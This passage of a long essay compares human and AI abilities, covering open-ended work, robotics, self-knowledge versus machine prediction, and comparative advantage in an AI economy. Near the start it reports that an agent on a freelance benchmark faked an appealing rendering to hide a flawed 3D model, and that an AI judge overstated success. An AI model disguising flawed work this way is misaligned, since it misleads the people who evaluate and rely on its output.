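Tests by other organisations support this. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 paid freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators judged the best agent's work at least as good as a professional's on 16.1% of projects in July 2026, up from 2.5% eight months earlier. When the organisers tried using an AI judge instead of human evaluators, it put one model's success rate almost three times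 too high. One agent had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building whose 3D model was flawed, and detecting this required opening the 3D file in the proper software. Together with Epoch's finding that models favour their own work, this is a reason for caution about having AI systems check each other.

Artificial Analysis, a testing company, built its AA-Briefcase test from the scattered emails, chat threads and meeting notes of projects lasting weeks. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reported in June 2026 that the best model met every criterion on only 3% of the 91 tasks. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable documents. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that they could have found only by combining several sources, and those errors are harder for a busy manager to spot.

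Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Leading conferences also reject most human papers, so the result would be more informative if the reviewers had judged papers by junior researchers as well.

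Whether a computer can check the result explains only part of where AI does badly. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reported that, by OpenAI's figures, the company's agents succeeded on an estimated 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analytical ones between August and October 2026, but on only 43% of those that involved building research infrastructure, even though software is much easier to check than a memo. Perhaps people accept a passable memo but can't accept a program that crashes. In that case, some of the success on open-ended work comes from lenient marking, and the true gap is wider than it looks. It is also possible that the infrastructure tasks were simply harder.

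Anthropic's own report on its latest model, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, acknowledges "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how new a small variation on existing work is. The blog post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* similarly describes OpenAI's model as solving extremely hard problems but struggling to work out what the user wanted.

Judging by the evidence from late 2026, people do open-ended work better than AI. This is the best-supported claim of a human advantage, but also the one most likely to go out of date. AI's success rate on freelance work rose more than sixfold in eight months, and the best AI score at Epoch rose by 17 points between two rounds a few weeks apart, assuming Epoch marked both the same way.

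### Physical skill

Moravec observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to make a computer match an adult at intelligence tests or draughts, and very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. Tasks that people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa, a pattern now called Moravec's paradox. Moravec argued that perception and movement have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so the brain does them well without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is much newer, and people do it slowly and badly, so it is easier for a machine to match them.

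A rival explanation is that developers lacked data on physical skills. They could train language models on trillions of words from the internet, but they had no comparable record of how hard to grip an egg. The gap between AI's language and physical skills should be slow to close if Moravec was right, but if data was the main obstacle, it should close as companies record more robots at work, or as general models learn enough about objects to need fewer recordings.

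Recent results favour the second possibility, though not decisively. RoboDojo tests how well an AI can control a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, against 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. It also beat most systems built specifically to control robots, and Anthropic says it improved even on tasks it had never trained for. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* describes an Anthropic video in which real robots controlled by the model solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap. The video is limited evidence, because Anthropic chose what to show and many small children can unscrew a bottle cap.

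Factories give a better idea of what robots can do reliably. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in November 2026 with a 96% success rate. That is impressive for a live line, but someone still has to be on hand to correct the one attempt in 25 that fails. Sorting parts is also far more predictable than cleaning a stranger's bathroom or lifting a frail patient out of bed.

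Driving is the everyday physical skill in which machines have come furthest. *What's left for humans?* gives a first-hand account of taking over from a self-driving Tesla a few times because it seemed to be entering the wrong lane, and finding each time that the car was right. Kapoor and colleagues say that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers but still meet resistance. So a machine's superior skill doesn't by itself determine how quickly people will hand over the work.

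*What's left for humans?* treats dexterity as a temporary human advantage over robots and presence as a lasting one. A database can also remember a pupil's name, but a teacher who remembers it is spending part of a finite life on that pupil. This argument would hold even if robots became gentler than any nurse, because it depends on who is there, not on how well they do the job. If robots become as skilled as human nurses, researchers could test how much patients care about human presence by letting them choose between the two.

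## Whether people know themselves better than machines can

Harari advises people to invest in self-knowledge, but he doesn't assume that machines will stay behind in it. In Nautilus' *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, an interview about his book *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, he described how people might hand over authority without anyone forcing them to:

1. An algorithm comes to make better choices for people, on average, than they make for themselves. It doesn't have to be perfect, because people make terrible mistakes even in their most important decisions.
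2. People learn this from experience and follow its recommendations on what to study, where to live, whom to marry and whom to vote for.
3. They lose the ability to decide through lack of practice, so the algorithm decides in practice even though they could still refuse.

His example of the last step was Google Maps, whose users, he said, lose their feel for their own city after a couple of years. The argument is conditional, and its first step is demanding. To choose well for someone, an algorithm would need to know what is good for them, as well as knowing facts about them and predicting what they will do. In a conversation that Thompson published as *When Tech Knows You Better Than You Know Yourself*, Harari recalled realising at 21 that he was gay, and said that a computer following his eyes as he watched television could have told him at 14. But Coca-Cola might have used the same eye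 movements to sell him a drink by putting a shirtless man in the advertisement, and he would have thought the purchase was his own free choice. Most of the research tests only whether machines can get the facts and the predictions right.

### What people get wrong about themselves

Psychologists have long doubted self-knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often can't observe what causes their own judgements. In one demonstration, they asked 52 passers-by in a shop to pick the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one furthest to the right almost four times as often as the one furthest to the left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

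In another demonstration, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon", which hinted at Tide, and later had to name a detergent. Such cues doubled the frequency of the answers they hinted at, from 10% to 20% on average. The students gave other explanations, such as that their mothers used Tide. People also reported influences that hadn't existed. When a power saw ran in the hall during a film, 55% of viewers said the noise had lowered their ratings, but it had not.

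Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain themselves by applying common-sense theories about why anyone would act that way. A human or machine observer could apply the same theories, so introspection would give people no advantage.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers, to avoid looking foolish, may have denied that the position of the stockings affected their choice. A philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that the position was a cause of the shoppers' decision process but not part of it, so failing to notice its effect was not a failure of introspection. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but anyone who wants to avoid manipulation also needs to know such causes.

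Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested whether people know how they make choices better than observers do. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, which differed in nine features such as size and traffic noise, and then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers compared these reports with the weights that a computer model inferred from the choices. The average correlation (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation) was 0.80 in the first study and 0.86 in a repeat. For choices between films it was 0.57. Observers who saw all the same choices, and earned a bonus for accuracy, reached about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. Before seeing the results, 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the people choosing homes.

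The conditions favoured accurate self-reports, since the researchers listed the features and told participants beforehand to notice how they were choosing. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, the importance that people said they gave each feature correlated with their actual choices at only 0.39 on average. The comparison with observers also can't show whether people know themselves better than machines do, because Morris and colleagues used a computer model's reading of the choices as the correct answer, so no participant could have been more accurate than the computer.

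These studies suggest that people can often report the factors they weighed but miss other influences, such as an item's position on a table or a word they had memorised. Advertisers can use this kind of influence, so self-knowledge is weakest where Harari most wants it as a defence.

How well people know their own character depends on the trait. Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, proposed that people judge themselves best on traits that others can't easily see, while others judge better on traits that people strongly want to have. She gave 165 volunteers a range of tasks to measure their traits objectively. According to Science 2.0, people were the best judges of their own anxiety, their friends were better judges of their intelligence and creativity, and even strangers could spot an extravert as well as anyone. *Believing in one's abilities*, which summarises a later series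 of studies of abilities, also reports that others often judged a person's verbal intelligence better than the person did.

### How well machines predict a person

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) used data from 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. A model that saw only which Facebook pages the volunteers had "liked" predicted their scores with a correlation of 0.56. Their Facebook friends, who answered a questionnaire about them, reached 0.49. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, only a spouse came close to the computer.

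That comparison could not show that the computer knew people better than they knew themselves, because it used each person's self-description as the target. More relevant to Harari is the finding that the computer's judgement of people's personality predicted some outcomes in their lives better than their own questionnaire scores did. Youyou and colleagues looked at outcomes such as drug use, political attitudes and physical health.

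Researchers now give a language model a detailed account of one person and ask it to answer as that person would. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which they have since updated with newer models, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI interviewer to interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and also had them fill in surveys. They then asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to predict each person's answers to other questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances.

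People don't always agree with themselves, so the participants answered the same questions again two weeks later. Only 79.5% of their answers matched. An early version of the study became known for a figure of 85%, but *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this was a normalised score and not the share of answers the simulation got right:

normalised accuracy = simulation's agreement with the person / person's agreement with themselves two weeks later

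Normalising makes every method look better, including methods that know nothing about the person:

| Method of predicting a person's answers | Answers matched | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from age, sex, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
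| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A better measure of how well a model predicts an individual is how much of the gap it closes between guessing the most common answer and matching how consistently the person repeats their own answers. That gap is 20.2 percentage points, and the best simulation closes 13.5 of them, or about two-thirds. Using only basic facts about the person closes about a twentieth.

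A machine could in principle score above 100%. Suppose someone would answer "yes" to a question nine times out of ten, depending on mood. Two independent answers from that person will match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), but a program that always predicts "yes" will be right 90% of the time. The program would beat the person's consistency without using any information the person lacked. The retest also measures consistency more than self-knowledge, because Park and colleagues asked people to answer again, not to predict what they would say.

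When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview, leaving 24 minutes of conversation, the model's accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The full interviews contained the answers to about one question in ten, so the model could simply retrieve them. For about four in ten, the interviews gave it a basis for inferring the answer. For example, someone who mentions studying full time probably has no boss.

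### Where the simulations fail

The simulations did much worse when money was at stake. Park and colleagues had the same participants play five economic games, including one in which they decided how much of a sum to share with another player. On a scale from 0 to 1, the participants' own choices differed by 0.21 on average when they played again two weeks later. The best-informed simulation was off by 0.29, no better than predicting the average choice for everybody (0.28), and it leaned too far towards whatever would earn the most. The researchers suggest that interviews may reveal people's values without showing how those values turn into behaviour. If so, a machine that learns about people from their own accounts will miss some of the same things they miss about themselves. A company that records what people do might avoid this problem, as Harari's example of eye movements suggests.

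Simulations also do poorly on unfamiliar questions. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built "digital twins" of people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on the people and their twins. The 164 outcomes included whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The twins' accuracy was 0.748, where 1 is perfect. Models given only demographic facts scored 0.746, and a model given no information about the person scored 0.734. The average correlation between twins and people was 0.20, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence.

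Park's team had earlier reported a much higher correlation, partly because it compared one person's answers across many questions, whereas Peng and colleagues compared many people's answers to one question. Predicting that everyone likes weekends and dislikes queues will score well on the first calculation, because nearly everyone does, but it won't distinguish one person from another.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) gives a similar warning about personality tests. A model can get a low average error by placing everyone near the middle, where most people are, and still fail to describe anyone unusual. Most models in the study stayed close to the population average, with GPT-4 a limited exception.

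Newer models with richer information capture individuals better. In the updated study by Park and colleagues, a simulation that knew only demographic facts agreed with the person 61% of the time and with a simulation of nobody in particular 75% of the time. With the interview and surveys added, it agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64% of the time. The questions were about politics, religion and family, which the interviews also covered, so this improvement may not extend to the new situations that Peng and colleagues used. None of these experiments tested whether machines can choose a career or a spouse for people better than people can for themselves, which Harari's argument requires them to do. However, a gap of seven points on a social survey doesn't justify saying that machines will never know people as well as people know themselves.

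### Feeling and deciding

Better predictions might still leave out what an experience feels like. The philosopher Frank Jackson made this point in 1982 with the story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Many philosophers think she learns something when she first sees red. Others think she only gains an ability, such as imagining red. On either view, she has to see red first. Similarly, a program could predict that someone will grieve for years even if neither the program nor the person knows what the grief will feel like.

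People's firsthand knowledge of their own experience is of limited help with decisions, because it covers only experiences they have already had. L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that nobody can know in advance what becoming a parent will be like for them. Someone deciding whether to have a first child therefore lacks the knowledge that is supposed to give people an advantage over machines. Statistics on thousands of similar parents may guide that person better than imagination.

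Accurate predictions of a person's behaviour can also leave out what that person wants on reflection. The technology critic Tristan Harris, who took part in the conversation with Harari and Thompson, described people who open YouTube to watch one video and realise three hours later how long they have stayed. The recommendation system predicted their behaviour better than they did, but its designers had built it to keep people watching. If those viewers regret the time they spent, their regret is also evidence about what they want.

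The philosopher Richard Moran argues in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that self-knowledge is partly commitment, which gives people an authority about their own minds that doesn't depend on being the best predictor. A person asked whether she thinks there will be a war normally makes up her mind by considering the likelihood of war, not the evidence about her own mind. Similarly, someone who answered "Will you take the job?" by looking up how often she had accepted such offers would be treating her decision as if she were predicting a stranger's choice. Moran also describes patients who believe an analyst's word that they resent someone but can't find the resentment when they think about that person. They know about the resentment but can't express it as their own attitude.

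If Moran is right, a correct prediction that a woman will resign doesn't answer her own question of whether to resign. Deciding would not be pointless for her even if a machine always predicted her decisions, just as choosing dinner isn't pointless when her husband knows what she will order.

But this supports only part of Harari's advice. Commitment matters for beliefs and intentions, which people can revise for reasons. Nobody can decide to be attracted to men or free of anxiety, and the fact that Harari missed for years was of this kind. On such matters, a friend or a program may have better evidence than the person does.

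Commitment is also little protection against manipulation. The man who buys Coca-Cola because of an advertisement still decides to buy it, and he could give reasons. Someone who controls which reasons occur to him can steer him while leaving the decision to him. People also need to understand the world, not only themselves, to commit themselves well. A voter making up her mind about a war needs to follow an argument, check a claim and notice when a number is implausible, and she would stop practising these skills if she followed the slogan.

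Predictions can help people keep their commitments. Moran borrows Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has sincerely resolved to quit but finds at the gaming table that his resolution won't stop him unless he makes it again. If a program told him he had a 90% chance of relapsing, he should stay away from the casino rather than conclude that he has already decided to gamble.

### Can people learn to know themselves?

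Harari meditates for two hours a day and goes on retreats of 30 to 60 days, and told Nautilus that this helps him recognise his biases and fears. Many therapies rest on a similar assumption, that people can learn to notice thoughts they normally miss. Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, compares these thoughts to the person in a gorilla suit whom viewers of a well-known psychology film fail to see because they are attending to something else. Morris thinks it is plausible that people could become aware of some hidden mental processes just by learning to attend to them, but has found very little direct evidence for this.

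People who go to therapy or learn to meditate often say that they understand themselves better, but a person can feel more insightful without being more accurate. Feeling better doesn't prove greater accuracy either, since some clinical researchers think therapy works by giving people a helpful story about themselves, whether or not it is true. In the experiments on choosing homes and films, Morris and colleagues asked participants how reflective and insightful they were, but the answers didn't predict how accurately participants reported their own choices.

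Reliance on self-report is a serious problem for much of the research on meditation. *A meta-analysis of the effects of mindfulness meditation training on self-reported interoception* (Treves, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined 29 randomised trials with 2,191 participants. Interoception means sensing the body's internal signals, such as heartbeat and hunger. The trials measured how well people thought they sensed these signals, so even a large benefit would not show that they had become more accurate.

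Researchers can measure how accurately people sense their own bodies by comparing the heartbeats they report feeling with a recording of their heart. *Effects of a Single Yoga Session on Cardiac Interoceptive Accuracy* summarises trials with conflicting results. People who practised attending to their bodies for eight weeks improved more than people who listened to an audiobook, and a nine-month programme of mental training also helped, but another team found no improvement from several kinds of mindfulness training. Even a clear success would show only that people can learn to sense their heartbeats, not that they can know their motives.

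Fox, Zakarauskas and colleagues (2012), in *Meditation Experience Predicts Introspective Accuracy*, studied meditators with between 1 and 15,000 hours of practice. The more experienced ones gave more accurate reports of how sensitive different parts of their bodies were to touch. But the researchers did not assign anyone to meditate, so people who were already accurate may have been more likely to keep meditating. The researchers also compared the reports with average sensitivity in earlier studies, not with each meditator's own, so someone who knew that fingertips are generally more sensitive than backs would have scored well.

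Feedback has better support than quiet reflection as a way to improve self-knowledge. In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (2019), Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues had people make difficult visual judgements, rate their confidence, and then learn how well their confidence had matched their results. They became better at telling when they were right, and the improvement carried over to a memory test they hadn't trained on. Morris cautions that they may have learned to estimate their accuracy from outward clues without becoming more aware of how they reached their judgements. That skill would still help someone decide whether to trust their own judgement over a machine's.

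The closest thing to a direct test of Harari's advice is a study of advertising. In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (2021), Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues showed 284 women ten advertisements for beauty products, half designed for extraverts and half for introverts, and asked which ones targeted their own personality. Guessing would have been right half the time. Women who first completed an unrelated questionnaire were right 64% of the time, and those who instead completed a short questionnaire on extraversion and received their results were right 90% of the time. In a second experiment, completing the extraversion questionnaire helped even without the results, but reading a description of extraversion did not.

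The study's design partly explains the size of the gain, because the researchers used the same questionnaire to tell women their personality type and to decide which answers were correct. They also tested whether women could recognise targeted advertisements, not whether they resisted them. Still, a few minutes of self-examination made the targeting much easier to recognise. It worked because the women examined the one trait the advertiser was using, and an advertiser who had inferred a different trait from years of browsing data would not tell them which one to examine.

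## Comparative advantage and its conditions

Economists' best-known reply to the fear that machines will leave people with nothing to do is comparative advantage, the idea that AI's time may be too valuable to use on every task. The principle is sound, but it gives less assurance about wages than many supporters suggest.

### Ricardo's cloth and wine

The English economist David Ricardo explained the principle in 1817 with an example about trade. In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, he supposed that England and Portugal need these numbers of men, working for a year, to make a batch of cloth or wine:

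| | Cloth | Wine |
|---|---|---|
| England | 100 | 120 |
| Portugal | 90 | 80 |

Portugal is better at making both cloth and wine. If each country makes one batch of each, England needs 220 men and Portugal 170. If England makes both batches of cloth and Portugal both batches of wine, they need 200 and 160. They can then swap a batch of cloth for a batch of wine and end up with the same goods, with 20 Englishmen and 10 Portuguese free to do something else.

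Trade helps because England and Portugal have different opportunity costs. To make a batch of cloth, Portugal gives up 1.125 batches of wine (90/80), while England gives up only 0.83 (100/120). England therefore has a comparative advantage in cloth, even though Portugal makes cloth more efficiently. In a footnote, Ricardo applied the same reasoning to two men who can both make shoes and hats, one of whom is better at both.

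Paul Samuelson, a Nobel laureate, illustrated comparative advantage with an employer who types faster than the typist he hires. In the economics blogger Noah Smith's version, a venture capitalist called Marc employs a secretary because an hour he spends typing is an hour he can't spend on deals. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used to tease Samuelson by asking him for one proposition in the social sciences that was both true and non-trivial. In a passage that Econlib reprinted in 2025, Samuelson said his answer was comparative advantage, though he thought of it some thirty years too late. He considered it non-trivial because thousands of important and intelligent people had failed to grasp it or believe it.

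In *Superintelligent AI Won't End Human Work*, an episode of his podcast The Context Window, the labour economist and Harvard College dean David Deming (2026) argued that work would survive even if machines were better than people at everything. He compared working with AI to trading tasks with a more capable colleague. In the next episode, he said that technology changes the price of skills rather than ending work. Mechanised farming, for example, made physical strength cheaper and literacy more valuable.

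He also pointed out that American farmers lost 99% of their tasks to machines, yet the median farm household is now worth $1.6 million. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most farming families left the land and those who stayed owe much of their wealth to owning it. Their success shows the financial benefit of owning something scarce rather than of working.

### The doctor and the engineer

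Smith applied the argument to AI in 2024 and republished it, with clarifications, as *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2026). He asked readers to imagine that AI is better than people at every task. In his example, an hour of work by one unit of compute can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor can produce $200 in the same time.

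Smith didn't say what the doctor could produce as an engineer, only that her other options are worth much less. Suppose it is $20 an hour. With one unit of compute and one hour of her time, there are two ways to divide the work:

| Who does what | Medicine | Engineering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as doctor, human as engineer | $1,000 | $20 | $1,020 |
| AI as engineer, human as doctor | $200 | $2,000 | $2,200 |

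The AI is five times better than the human at medicine, but total output is highest when the human does the medical work. A hospital comparing prices would also hire the human doctor. The owner of the compute can earn $2,000 by selling it to an engineering firm, so the hospital would have to pay at least that much for compute that produces $1,000 of medical care.

The most the doctor can earn depends on the rent for compute. In an hour, she produces a fifth as much medical value as one unit of compute, so the hospital could replace an hour of her work by renting a fifth of a unit. At a rent of $2,000, that would cost $400. Her work is worth only $200, so she can earn up to that amount. At $1,000, replacing her would cost exactly $200. Below that, her wage can't exceed a fifth of the rent, or the hospital would switch to AI.

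| Rent for one unit of compute | Cost of replacing her hour with AI | Highest wage she can earn |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $400 | $200 |
| $1,000 | $200 | $200 |
| $500 | $100 | $100 |
| $50 | $10 | $10 |

Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, gave a general rule for when people will do a task:

w/L < c/A

Here w is the hourly wage, c is the rent for a unit of compute, and L and A are the hourly output of a person and a unit of compute, respectively, on that task. The rule is equivalent to w < c × L/A. In Smith's example, L/A is one fifth, which gives the last column of the table for rents below $1,000.

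If the AI rents for $50 an hour, the doctor still has a comparative advantage in medicine. She is a fifth as productive as the AI there, but only a hundredth as productive in engineering. Medicine is therefore the better job for her, but it pays at most $10 an hour.

The maximum wage depends on the ratio L/A as much as on the rent. Deming thinks a successful five-minute unstructured conversation takes far more computing than choosing a good chess move. If AI needed ten units of compute to match an hour of a person's work on some social task, that person could earn up to $500 an hour even at a rent of $50 per unit. However, language models already hold long conversations for a few cents, so his claim depends on how much better people are at the parts that matter. Each improvement in AI also reduces the compute needed, which lowers the maximum wage.

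### Gains from trade without a promised wage

Comparative advantage guarantees only that both sides can do better by trading than by producing everything themselves. It doesn't determine how they share the gain. In Ricardo's example, England benefits from any price above 0.83 batches of wine for a batch of cloth, and Portugal from any price below 1.125. At 0.84, Portugal gets nearly all of the gain. A May 2026 Econlib essay made the same point about AI. It added that the lowest wage employers must offer falls with the price of compute, and cited a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which wages converge on the cost of the compute needed to replicate a worker's skills.

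The argument from comparative advantage compares trade with producing everything yourself, which is an odd baseline for a modern worker. A doctor was already trading with her patients before AI arrived. If they leave her for a machine, she may be worse off than before, even though taking whatever work remains is still better than producing everything herself. As a group, people could in principle ignore AI and keep trading with one another, so they can't end up poorer overall in a model where labour is the only scarce input. In reality, they would also need to keep the land and energy they use now.

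Land and energy also determine how much a fall in the doctor's wage from $200 to $10 would hurt. When a unit of compute rents for $1,000, her $200 pays for a fifth of a unit, and when it rents for $50, her $10 also pays for a fifth. If she bought only things that compute can produce by itself, such as legal advice or films, her wage would buy as much as before. But if the price of housing hadn't changed, her wage would buy only a twentieth as much of it. How well she lives would depend mainly on whether AI makes food, homes and heating cheaper or competes with her for the land and energy needed to produce them.

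### What has to limit AI

Smith complained in 2026 that many readers had taken him to mean that people would definitely keep good jobs. He had said only that they could, provided that something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. In the typist story, that limit is Marc's time, because there is only one of him.

Compute may meet the condition, because the world has a finite amount of it at any moment and people don't need chips to think or lift things. Energy and land don't meet it, because people need both to live. If all it took to get more AI was more energy, Smith wrote, "it could make economic sense to starve human beings" to run more of it. Owners of AI could outbid people for fuel, electricity and eventually food. He gave two precedents for markets sending local resources to richer buyers elsewhere. Agribusiness takes most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes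 leaves nearby households short, and historians think growing cash crops worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

Smith doubts that energy will be the only bottleneck. He cites Rock's Law, which holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices haven't risen in the same way, so he infers that something else makes chips hard to produce. That is reasonable for factories, but it doesn't show that compute will stay expensive, because newer factories also make far more powerful chips. Econlib reports that the cost of running an AI system as good as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024.

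The same essay argues that such falls can't continue. The transistor gates on today's chips are about 48 nanometres apart and the smallest possible gate is about 0.34 nanometres wide, so it concludes that density can improve only about 140-fold more. This looks too pessimistic. Shrinking a chip's features 140-fold in both directions would fit about 20,000 times as many into the same area, though engineers may never get close to that. Chips also didn't become 280 times denser in two years, so most of the saving must have come from elsewhere, including better software, which isn't limited by the size of atoms.

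A law could create a limit where no natural one exists. Smith now wants rules to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need, though perhaps not the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders advocates. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a rebuttal to Smith's original post, objects that this changes the argument. Economics was supposed to guarantee people work, but Smith's argument now relies on governments refusing to let them starve. The objection is fair, and Smith's clarification largely accepts it. His claim that people can keep good jobs therefore depends partly on how much political influence they keep.

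### Horses

Sceptics often ask why comparative advantage didn't stop machines from replacing horses. The United States had 4.3 million horses in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920, according to *You are not a horse* (Economic Forces, 2026). By 1960, farms had only about 3 million horses and mules. Horses must still have had a comparative advantage in some tasks, but that didn't make most of them worth keeping.

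Smith explains that keeping horses took scarce resources that had other uses. Feed became cheaper, but stables took up city land, and looking after the animals took human time. Once motor vehicles arrived, that land and time were more profitable elsewhere. An owner loses money on a horse that earns less than its upkeep, no matter how much better the horse is at pulling carts than at anything else.

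Economic Forces replies that people do many jobs and horses did essentially one. When a machine makes something cheaper, buyers spend what they save on something else, which may need human work. Demand for labour would fall to zero only if no dollar that anyone spent reached a worker at any point, including the people who shipped the product or cleaned the factory. The newsletter supposes that AI takes over 85% of the economy, and that workers receive at least 30% of what people spend on the rest. Labour would then receive at least this share of all spending:

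0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045, or 4.5%

If workers receive about 60% of income today, the economy would have to grow about thirteenfold before a 4.5% share matched what they get now. That is conceivable if AI makes everyone much richer. But the 15% and the 30% are assumptions, and whether people will go on buying each other's work is the question in dispute. The newsletter also accepts that if AI became a perfect substitute for human labour, employers would use only AI if it were even slightly cheaper.

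People, unlike horses, can also learn new trades, own shares in the machines and vote. The horse is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to people, but it is a good counterexample to the claim that comparative advantage guarantees a living. The number of horses grew through eighty years of railway building, so rising employment in the early years of a technology is weak evidence of its eventual effect on jobs.

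### Copying workers

Krugman (2026) recounts in *Technology, Capital and Skills* that Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that workers had nothing to fear from machines. In 1821, Ricardo added a passage to his book admitting that his views had changed considerably and that machinery could harm workers.

Ricardo's chapter on trade contains another condition, which bears directly on AI. He wrote that if capital and labour could move freely, English investors and consumers in both countries would be best off with both the cloth and the wine made in Portugal. English weavers kept their work because investors disliked sending money abroad and people disliked leaving home. So the argument holds only if the number of workers in Portugal stays roughly fixed.

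AI makes that assumption doubtful, since an owner with spare chips can copy a trained model in minutes. Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR who used to work at OpenAI, makes this argument. Deming calls him a "friendly adversary" on whether comparative advantage survives when AI is free and can be copied without limit. Marc's secretary was safe because nobody could copy Marc, but word-processing software is easy to copy, and few executives now employ a typist.

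Hendrickson replies that every new AI agent needs compute. Adding agents raises the demand for compute and therefore its price, which makes people cheap by comparison, so some tasks stay with them. He adds that a richer society invents new products and divides work into finer tasks, so the list of jobs isn't fixed. But he concedes that wages fall relative to the price of compute as this happens, and that comparative advantage would be little comfort if everyone lived at subsistence level.

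Smith argues that no amount of compute can make comparative advantage irrelevant, because more AI makes society richer, richer people want more from AI, and the value of its best uses rises. He concludes that the opportunity cost of using AI for anything else keeps rising "without limit".

This would be true if the supply of compute couldn't keep up with demand. Suppose instead that companies can build and run another unit for $50 an hour, including a normal profit. They will keep adding units as long as the rent is higher than that. Engineering firms will take on the $2,000 projects first, then the $1,000 ones, and eventually projects worth only $50. A hospital that wants an AI doctor can then pay $50 for an additional unit instead of taking one from a $2,000 project. The opportunity cost of a unit can't stay above the cost of providing another one. Similarly, people couldn't live without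 water, but a litre from the tap costs almost nothing because the supplier can easily provide another.

Smith's claim therefore holds while chip factories can't expand fast enough, or if a law caps the number of data centres. It also holds if the uses of AI multiply faster than the chips, which is possible but hard to predict. The stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, so the uses would have to multiply very quickly. If scarce energy or land keeps compute expensive, the doctor's wage may hold up while her food and housing become more expensive, which is the danger he described.

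### Slow and unreliable partners

In Ricardo's model, countries trade finished goods at no cost. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* objects that dealing with people takes effort. An AI might finish many jobs in less time than it would need to explain them to a person, and it would also have to find that person and agree on a price.

Suppose an AI has to brief the doctor in the example and check her work. At a rent of $1,000 or less, each hour she works saves the hospital a fifth of an hour on one unit of compute, or 12 minutes. If briefing and checking take the AI more than 12 minutes on one unit for each hour she works, the hospital is better off without her even if she works for nothing. A lower rent doesn't change this, because it reduces the cost of managing her and the value of her work by the same proportion.

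The more valuable an AI's time is, the more it costs to have it manage people. This weakens one reader's reply to the rebuttal, that AI will be too busy with work such as fusion research and curing disease to take ordinary jobs. If an AI rents for $2,000 an hour, six minutes of its attention costs $200, as much as the doctor's hour is worth. A better reply is that a small, cheap model or a person could do the briefing. That would work for routine tasks, but less well where only a capable AI can tell whether the work is right.

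Mistakes are a separate cost that doesn't fall when compute gets cheaper. The rebuttal gives the examples of a surgeon who is less successful than an AI and a delivery driver who is less safe. If a human driver caused $15 more damage an hour than an AI, and compute was so cheap that the most he could earn was $10 an hour, the company would lose money even if he worked for free. This affects jobs where a worker's mistakes can damage valuable things or endanger other people's lives. It matters much less in jobs such as sweeping leaves, where little can go wrong.

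People also take a long time to change jobs. Smith himself worries that medicine could pass from people to AI and back within ten years, as compute became cheaper and then scarcer, and that medical schools would decline in between. In his example, a student who began training when a unit of compute rented for $1,500 could expect to earn up to $200 an hour. If the rent had fallen to $500 by the time she qualified, she could earn at most $100 an hour, and she could not know whether to wait for the rent to recover or retrain.

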